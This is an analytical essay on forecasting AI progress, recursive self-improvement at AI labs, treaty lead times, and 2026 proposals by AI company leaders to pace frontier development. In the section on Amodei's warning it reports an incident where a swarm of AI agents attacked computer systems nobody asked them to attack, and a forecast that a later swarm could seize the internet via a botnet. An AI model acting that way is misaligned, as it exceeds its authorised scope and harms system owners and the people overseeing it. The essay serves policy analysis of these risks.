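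Chip sales alone are a poor guide to the pace of AI, though. Models improved faster than most people expected while sales growth was slowing. Newer chips also run AI agents much more efficiently. Epoch's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch expects that pace to slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo tried to estimate how slower growth in computing power and research staff would affect their own projection. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the slowdown included, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

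### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised.

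The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, explains how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy, so Anthropic's own AI supplied both the evidence and the ratings. The second model rated none of the work as fully autonomous, but more than 90% as at least a collaboration between people and AI.

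The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster research goes. If AI takes over a share a of the work, does it instantly and changes nothing else, the speed-up is

S = 1 / (1 − a)

If AI does 26% of the work instantly and the rest goes no faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.35. A comment on an essay by Kwa about Anthropic's output applies the same reasoning to coding. If coding is half the work and the other half can't go any faster, even instant code can at most double total output. A larger gain at Anthropic must come from AI's help with the tasks that people still lead.

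METR tried to measure the gain in capabilities directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, and most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared that view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share on a logarithmic scale gives a speedup from AI of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used. The ends of METR's range would give about 1.2 and 2.4.

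Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private statements had differed in emphasis. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it called an overall speed-up above 2 plausible, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed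 the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), taking METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

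A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI now does much of the work on each new model while the rate of improvement stays about the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term more loosely, or the situation may have changed. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether Anthropic is ahead of Google or just measures progress differently.

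Forecasts diverge most on this question because self-improvement affects the rate of progress, and a change in the rate accumulates. Take a milestone that is ten years away at the old pace. If research now runs s times as fast and stays at that speed, the wait is 10/s years. If the speed also doubles every year, the wait T satisfies

s × (2^T − 1) / ln 2 = 10

| Speed-up today (s) | Wait if the speed stays constant | Wait if the speed doubles every year |
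|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 7.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 5.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

The yearly doubling is only an illustration, but it shows why two people who accept METR's estimate can still disagree by years about when a milestone will arrive. The gap is wider for more distant milestones, so the potential disagreement is largest among people who think superintelligence is still a long way off. With a speed-up of 2, a milestone 30 years away at the old pace would take 15 years if the speed stays constant and 3.5 years if it doubles every year.

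Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. That is some evidence for continued growth, but it comes from one company over roughly a year. A shortage of computing power for experiments might start to matter only once AI does most of the research.

### What more data could settle

Better measurement could narrow the uncertainty about how much AI speeds up research today. Evaluators could repeat METR's assessment at other companies, using the same definitions. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own risk staff's. Trials on real work, like Epoch's, would show how far test scores overstate what models can do. METR could resolve some of the disagreement about time horizons by adding longer tasks.

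Some existing data are less useful than they look. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to estimate risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly worded, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Controlled trials are more trustworthy but go out of date quickly. One METR trial of coding tools from early 2025 found that programmers took longer when they could use AI, but those tools may no longer be in use by the time negotiators read the result.

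Some uncertainty will probably last until the capability arrives or clearly fails to. Nobody can check in advance whether AI that has automated AI research will run into a new obstacle, or whether its skill will carry over to fields where experiments are slow. The arrival date also depends on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made.

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for the Automated Coder show how much of the disagreement lies in this lasting part, even among people who share a model:

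| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters differ by five months on when the Automated Coder will have a 10% chance of having arrived, and by 40 years on when that chance will reach 90%. Waiting for them to agree on the later date would take decades, but they already agreed in August that it might arrive within a year.

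### Errors that make an agreement late or premature

An agreement will come too late if governments time it to a forecast that puts a capability too far in the future. They could make that mistake by judging capability from the slow pace of economic change, since most forecasters were right about employment but wrong about mathematics. They could also assume that research will continue at its present speed, or rely on companies' public statements when private evidence points to faster progress. For example, a government that had acted only on risks forecast to have at least an even chance of arriving in 2025 would have had no rules on biological risk ready when OpenAI raised its rating.

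Forecasts that overestimate progress can lead governments to make an agreement before anyone knows what it needs to control. Governments might take a high test score as proof that AI can already do a profession's work, or assume from a few months of acceleration at one company that the whole industry is speeding up. They could then restrict useful systems, or limit a quantity that turns out to have little to do with the danger. If the predicted capability fails to appear, people will also be less likely to believe the next warning.

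Unreliable AI performance is a good reason to delay rules that assume AI will soon run hospitals or power grids, where a single failure can cause serious harm. It is much less of a reason to delay rules on cyberattacks, because an attacker whose AI succeeds only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts.

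## From a forecast to a deadline

Negotiators can turn a forecast into a deadline by comparing it with an agreement's lead time, L. This is the number of years states need to negotiate the agreement, bring it into force and make its verification work. F(t) is again the forecaster's probability that a capability has arrived by time t, with t now counted in years from today. If governments start now, there is a probability F(L) that the capability arrives before the agreement is working. If they wait s years first, that probability is F(L + s).

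The latest safe date to start work on an agreement can be years before the date a capability is forecast to arrive. In August 2026, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. A government that accepted at most a 10% risk of it arriving before an agreement was in place, and expected the agreement to take four years, would have had to begin by June 2023.

The calculation assumes that AI companies keep up their pace during the talks. If they slowed down, F(L) would fall even if the negotiators took just as long.

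### How long an agreement takes

Lead time has four parts. Governments must first want an agreement, then negotiate a text, ratify it so that it enters into force, and set up verification.

*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate, for a treaty between at least the United States and China that would restrict dangerous training runs and check compliance. Guest thinks such a treaty would need a "risk awareness moment", after which an audience is worried enough about extreme risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. This would have to happen among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, which could then offer the other incentives to join. Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2026 suggests that the US government had not reached that point, so the wait for political agreement is added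 to the other parts.

From the risk awareness moment to a signed text, Guest expects about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight. The estimate starts from the time states took to negotiate five groups of earlier agreements:

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean negotiating time |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
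| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Those proposed by a great power and related to security | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, but it would be 3.3 years without the safeguards agreements. Guest then shortened the estimate slightly, mainly because leaders who fear a catastrophe should move faster, though they might stall while they learn which safety measures work.

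A follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre initially estimated that an agreement would take one to two years, because its author expected frightened governments to agree in principle and settle the details later. The author then adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the question more closely. The shorter estimate is therefore only an intuition, though governments have concluded some treaties that quickly.

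| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | From talks to signature | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first US draft) | July 1968 | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | 9 months | 1 year 3 months |
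| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | About 13 years | 4 years 3 months |

These durations depend heavily on when one starts counting. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took nine months to negotiate, but chemists had published their warning in 1974 and states had signed a framework convention in 1985. The final round of talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted less than two weeks, after almost five years of failure. The negotiators succeeded by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on how to inspect them. An AI treaty might come together in a year if others had already done the groundwork, or if the parties dropped whatever was hardest to check.

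Guest gives a 70% chance that within six months of signature the treaty would be in force or countries would mostly be following it anyway. Of the four treaties in the table, only the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force that quickly, and the Council of Europe's AI convention has gone more than two years without entering into force. Guest's estimate therefore relies on governments complying before they have to.

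Verification is the part with the least evidence. The Bristol AI Safety Centre estimates that inspectors would need six to 12 months to get oversight running, or one to three months with good preparation, for example if chip makers had already begun to monitor how customers use their chips. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors began work soon after it took effect. However, those inspectors had four years to prepare after the treaty was signed. Even a year may be optimistic, given that technical tools are missing, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* pointed out.

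A dispute over verification can delay a signed treaty for years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it entered into force only in 1990, after each side had measured the other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites that experiment as a case where rivals worked together on verification and helped arms control progress. Governments could run similar trials on data centres before they have a treaty to enforce.

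Guest's figure of four years, plus six months for entry into force and six to 12 months for verification, comes to at least five years. If a draft were already finished, inspection methods had been tested and leaders were frightened, the total might be little more than one year.

### Three forecasters

Suppose that in December 2026 three forecasters have medians at the end of 2028, 2032 and 2040. Their medians, m, are then 2, 6 and 14 years away. The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival is the same in every year until the capability exists, which gives

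F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The first three rows of the table use this formula. The last two show forecasters with nearly the same late median but different early tails. One expects arrival around 2040, with 80% of the probability between 2034 and 2053 (a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.5). The other, from the earlier example, puts 20% on a fast route, here spread evenly over 2027 and 2028.

| Median | Shape of the forecast | F(L), L = 1 year | F(L), L = 2 years | F(L), L = 4 years | Added risk if a four-year agreement starts two years later |
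|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Same chance every year | 29% | 50% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| End of 2032 | Same chance every year | 11% | 21% | 37% | 13 points |
| End of 2040 | Same chance every year | 5% | 9% | 18% | 8 points |
| End of 2040 | Clustered around the median | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 4 points |
| Mid 2039 | 20% on a fast route | 10% | 20% | 23% | 6 points |

A forecaster whose median is 14 years away can still see an 18% or 23% chance that an agreement will come too late if it takes four years to reach. Few governments would ignore those odds of a serious danger. But a late median can also leave very little chance of an early arrival. If the forecaster's dates cluster around 2040, the risk is only 0.6%, and the main worry is that the talks will take longer. If they took eight years, the top of Guest's range, the risk would rise to 13%.

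Someone who expects the capability in 2028 thinks a treaty that takes four years will probably come too late anyway, so starting it promptly gains relatively little. Delaying the treaty therefore does no more harm under a 2028 forecast than under a 2032 forecast. The earlier forecast gives more reason to look for something faster, such as the emergency hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

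Another option is to slow AI down so that there is time for a treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for a verified US–China slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years instead of one, partly because governments would otherwise have too little time to work out policy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to an essay by Amodei, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research first, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. Lifland wants China to join the slowdown because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of it, far longer than the US lead over China.

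### The cost of starting too early

Whether to start now also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let C be the extra cost of starting now instead of in s years, D the loss that a working agreement would prevent if the capability arrived, and q the chance that the talks succeed at all. On this reasoning, governments should start now if

q × [F(L + s) − F(L)] × D > C

A possible value for q comes from Guest, who thought there was about a 40% chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously enough to succeed eventually, if policy elites and the public in both countries had reached their risk awareness moment and advocates pushed hard. The main obstacles were distrust of China's compliance, the burden of the restrictions and disputes over verification.

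With q at 40%, a four-year lead time and a possible delay of two years, a forecaster with a 2040 median who sees the same chance every year should start now if the extra cost is below about 3% of the loss. If the forecaster's dates cluster around 2040 instead, the threshold is about 1.6%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 30 in the probability that a four-year agreement would be too late, but only by a factor of two in the extra cost that would justify starting now.

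A forecast may justify opening talks well before it justifies limits. Drafting texts and testing inspection methods takes few resources. Guest suggested that groups concerned with the long-term risks of AI devote about eight full-time people a year to international safety agreements. A binding cap on training could have much larger downsides, such as delayed medicines and lost growth, if the danger turned out to be decades away.

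Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and doctoral candidate Sayash Kapoor reject this way of deciding in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from many past crashes, but nobody has a comparable set of past cases or a precise model for catastrophic AI risk. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are also uncertain. Restricting who can build powerful AI might even increase the danger, because everyone would then depend on a few companies' models and be exposed to any flaw in them.

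They also object on democratic grounds. A state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it is unclear how a cost calculation could include a breach of that principle.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right. Their list includes early-warning systems, harmful-incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and more international cooperation on AI. An international channel for reporting incidents or shared testing standards would fit this approach well, but a treaty restricting who may train powerful models would not.

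The critics' objection to the estimates is sound, but a government that decides to wait is also betting on when the capability will arrive. It can at least ask how small the probability of early arrival would have to be for waiting to make sense. Almost any forecast in the table justifies starting inexpensive steps now, such as verification research. The decision on a costly cap could depend on which forecast the government uses, so the critics' objection carries weight in that case.

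Narayanan and Kapoor also advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Getting ready takes time too. If a treaty takes four years, a government that starts preparing only when it sees AI accelerate will not have the treaty in time.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies instead that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years and go on to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor rule out. This challenges their expectations, but it is itself a forecast, so it doesn't answer their complaint about method. The two camps agree on some near-term steps. They published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor named transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures both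 sides support.

### The claim that the opportunity is shrinking

The calculations so far assume that an agreement would be as easy to reach in 2030 as it is now. A separate argument for starting early is that agreement gets harder every year, no matter when the forecast capabilities arrive.

One reason for a deadline is that inspectors will have more sites to check as more countries and companies acquire chips. For now, an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Better software also lets developers train an equally capable model with less hardware. Controls on chips would be pointless if AI outgrew hardware limits, and the Bristol AI Safety Centre put the chance of that at 20–40% at around the time that AI becomes able to raise world economic growth above 20% a year.

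Interests also become entrenched, because companies that have spent heavily on data centres need to earn the money back, and their investors and customers come to depend on them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. The British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. The digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated a 60–80% chance that societies would become irreversibly dependent on AI, perhaps two years before it transforms the economy.

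A rough calculation shows how much a shrinking opportunity for talks could matter. It uses the 2040 forecaster who gives the capability the same chance of arriving each year, and assumes a four-year lead time and a 40% chance that talks succeed. Starting now gives a 33% chance of a working agreement before the capability arrives. Starting in two years gives 30% if the talks are just as likely to succeed, but 22% if their chance of success has fallen to 30%. In the second case, most of the loss comes from the shrinking opportunity rather than the added risk that the capability arrives first. The fall to 30% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how quickly the opportunity shrinks.

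It might even grow, because verification methods could improve and incidents could make governments more worried. The Bristol AI Safety Centre gave at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time for the kind of treaty Guest describes, but it made that estimate when GPT-4 was new, well before forecasters moved their dates forward in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the evidence about chips but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that as training gets cheaper, monitoring data centres becomes impractical and enforcement requires ever harsher measures. They write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that rivals can match the most capable models within months. Restricting access to a capability would then gain only a few months, which they would rather spend making hospitals, power grids and other likely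 targets harder to attack.

This is a strong argument against spending four years on a treaty that only keeps existing capabilities out of others' hands. It is a weaker argument against a treaty that slows all the leading developers down together, because followers can't copy a model that nobody has built. But such a treaty would have to cover every developer close to the frontier, and their number grows as training gets cheaper. If governments want that kind of agreement, the spread of chips is a reason to seek it sooner.

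### Hasty rules and missed dates

A deadline can push governments into writing bad rules that nobody later removes. In a 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. They warn that every new technology with dangerous uses would invite the same response, until emergency measures became a permanent expansion of government power. They point to the FBI's surveillance powers, which grew after terrorists began using dynamite.

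Their other examples are more reassuring. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but lawmakers narrowed the bill before it passed. Bad rules can therefore be corrected, but these were one country's rules, and changing a treaty would require the consent of other governments too.

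The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows a different cost of haste. By leaving out underground tests, the negotiators got a treaty in 1963, but both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol began with a promise to halve the use of certain chemicals, and three years later the parties strengthened it to phase them out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI, with some measures that states could adopt immediately within a structure that adapts to new research. This would reduce the risk of permanent mistakes, provided the parties can agree on changes, but under the Council of Europe's AI convention, any one party can block an amendment.

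Missed dates are another danger because they make later warnings less credible. A forecaster can limit the damage by stating a probability. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, so a year without it wouldn't prove him wrong. But newspapers and ministers tend to remember the date and forget the odds. A diplomat who expects this should argue that negotiations take a long time, which will still be true if the forecast slips. Lost trust also belongs in C, and it is greater for a campaign built on one dramatic year.

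### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that forecasts will move governments to act. They argue that AI diplomacy has stalled because of the parties' interests, not a lack of foresight. The United States leads and has no incentive to bind its own companies, while China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. Rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or a loss of control over a system, makes inaction too damaging.

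Their main historical evidence is that disasters often prompt states to act on risks that experts had long understood. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 led to agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and the creation of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

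A crisis alone isn't enough to produce international agreement, however. COVID-19 killed millions of people worldwide, but governments competed for vaccines, argued over the virus's origin and built few lasting institutions to handle the next pandemic. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It led to reforms in Britain but few internationally, because no international body had the authority or a plan ready. Governments' commitments on climate change also fall short of the problem.

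Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, it occurs in a field with trusted experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. A serious AI incident could easily fail to meet the first two conditions. If an American company's model damaged Chinese banks, the Chinese government might suspect an attack, and the US government might see no reason to limit its own industry.

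A crisis shortens a treaty's lead time mainly by speeding up politics and negotiation. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, states adopted two conventions, on early warning of accidents and on emergency help, but they didn't adopt one with binding duties on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. Even in a crisis, states can't produce tested inspection equipment or train inspectors in a few weeks, so a treaty that needs them would still be slow.

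Waiting for a crisis is also risky if the crisis is the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Wilkinson and colleagues call reliance on a crisis "explicitly second-best" and want governments to prepare beforehand, for example by drafting treaty texts. Even if a forecast persuades nobody to sign an agreement, it can help governments judge how soon those preparations need to be ready.

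## What AI company leaders have told governments

In 2026 the heads of the biggest AI companies gave governments some of the most alarming forecasts, along with plans for responding to them. These executives know about unreleased models and internal research that other forecasters can only guess at, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from what governments do.

### Amodei's warning

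In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI does more of the work of building its successors. He fears that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR's October assessment supports his claim of a speed-up at Anthropic. He thinks the same process is starting across the industry, but this is harder to confirm because Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October.

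The second reason is an incident named after OpenAI and the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks hurt no one and did little economic damage.

Amodei is more worried about a later swarm that behaves just as badly but is more capable. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Counting from the essay's publication, that means between March and September 2027.

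The forecast depends on companies not fixing the misbehaviour in the meantime and on capabilities growing enough to make it catastrophic. Rapid growth is plausible, since at METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, the length of task that models can complete grows 2.6-fold in six months and 6.9-fold in a year. But agents that can finish tasks seven times as long can't necessarily seize the internet. Defenders will have better AI too, and the swarm would have to keep control while people tried to shut it out.

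Amodei presented this as a worry about what a swarm could do and gave no probability. If nothing has happened by October 2027, he could fairly reply that the capability existed but no swarm used it, or that companies heeded his warning. News coverage made the forecast sound more precise. The summary of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave only the early end of the range, "as soon as six months from now".

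Hardly any treaty could be working by then. Even one with a finished draft and tested inspection methods would take a little over a year to start working, according to the estimates in the previous section. Amodei's plan therefore begins with a step a company can take on its own.

### What extra time could buy

People have proposed pausing AI since at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a pause. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI.

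Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue their intended aims).

A simple formula shows what changed. Let R be the risk without any delay, and r the share of the remaining risk that a year of alignment research removes. After k extra years, the risk is

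R × (1 − r)^k

If each extra year removes 5% of the remaining risk, two extra years leave about 90% of it, whereas if each removes 40%, they leave 36%. Amodei now thinks the yearly rate is much higher than it was in 2023. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the rate.

His comparison with bacteria may also apply to current models. If the most dangerous behaviour appears only in far more capable systems, research on today's models will remove less of the risk than he hopes. The comparison also covers only laboratory research. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to draft treaty texts and develop ways of inspecting data centres, neither of which requires capable models.

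### The three steps and China

Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean that companies stop training models. They would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for other companies.
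2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiver from the US government.

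Verification is the main difficulty in the third step. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to checking any promise to slow down. China would have to give outsiders similar access to its companies, and Wilkinson and colleagues think it cannot accept this. The method therefore works least well between the United States and China, where trust is lowest.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. Amodei argues that if they slowed by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects would run the same risks of losing control, and if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily.

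This limit is hard to reconcile with his hope for one or two extra years. Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals can match the most capable models within months. If the lead is six months, his rule lets American companies gain at most six months. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China.

Amodei wants both a longer American lead and an agreement with China. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. But measures that lengthen the lead make an agreement less attractive to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer,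 pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a better model would lead to military domination, since someone still has to build the drones and train the units that use them. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey Beijing. This second objection is weaker, because Amodei's argument covers both possibilities.

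In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again supported both talks with China and export controls. He welcomed a new US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents and outlined a US law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

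### Altman and Hassabis

Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told OpenAI's staff at a meeting that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other developers. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that the meeting came days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. On the day the essay appeared, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

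Sam Altman's public argument was different from Amodei's. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he said that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. That reason would still hold if AI progress turned out slower than expected.

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a plan two months earlier. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that he believes progress has been faster than expected and AGI is imminent. He wants the United States to set up an industry-run standards body for frontier AI. Companies would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls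 for AI oversight* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) adds that the body would develop benchmarks for dangerous abilities, such as those in cybersecurity, and that Hassabis hoped to launch it by the end of 2026.

Amodei wants to slow down now, while Hassabis would wait for test results. Waiting makes sense for anyone who doubts the forecasts, because development slows only if the tests reveal danger. However, a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, so a test 30 days before release may come too late to catch AI that is already speeding up AI research. Evaluators who can watch the training process have a better chance of noticing this.

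Hassabis sees the American body as a starting point for shared international standards. ITPro questions why China would follow rules written by an American organisation. At the G7 summit in June, company leaders had already offered to share some oversight with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society also help write the standards.

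Fortune (2026) reports that Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. The companies had a practical reason to like the plan, because a body they run themselves would probably be more predictable than the government. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that Washington had twice intervened within five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

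### The case for pressing ahead

Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang argued that people make AI safe by developing it in the open, and that nobody should have to trust a few companies working in private.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has used a short timeline to superintelligence to argue for building faster. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that it was in sight, that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves slowly, and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. He concluded that Meta should give everyone a superintelligence of their own. Amodei also believes the technology is close but disagrees with him about what to do in the time that remains. Opinion within Meta is also divided, since the chief scientist of Meta AI and dozens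 of other employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

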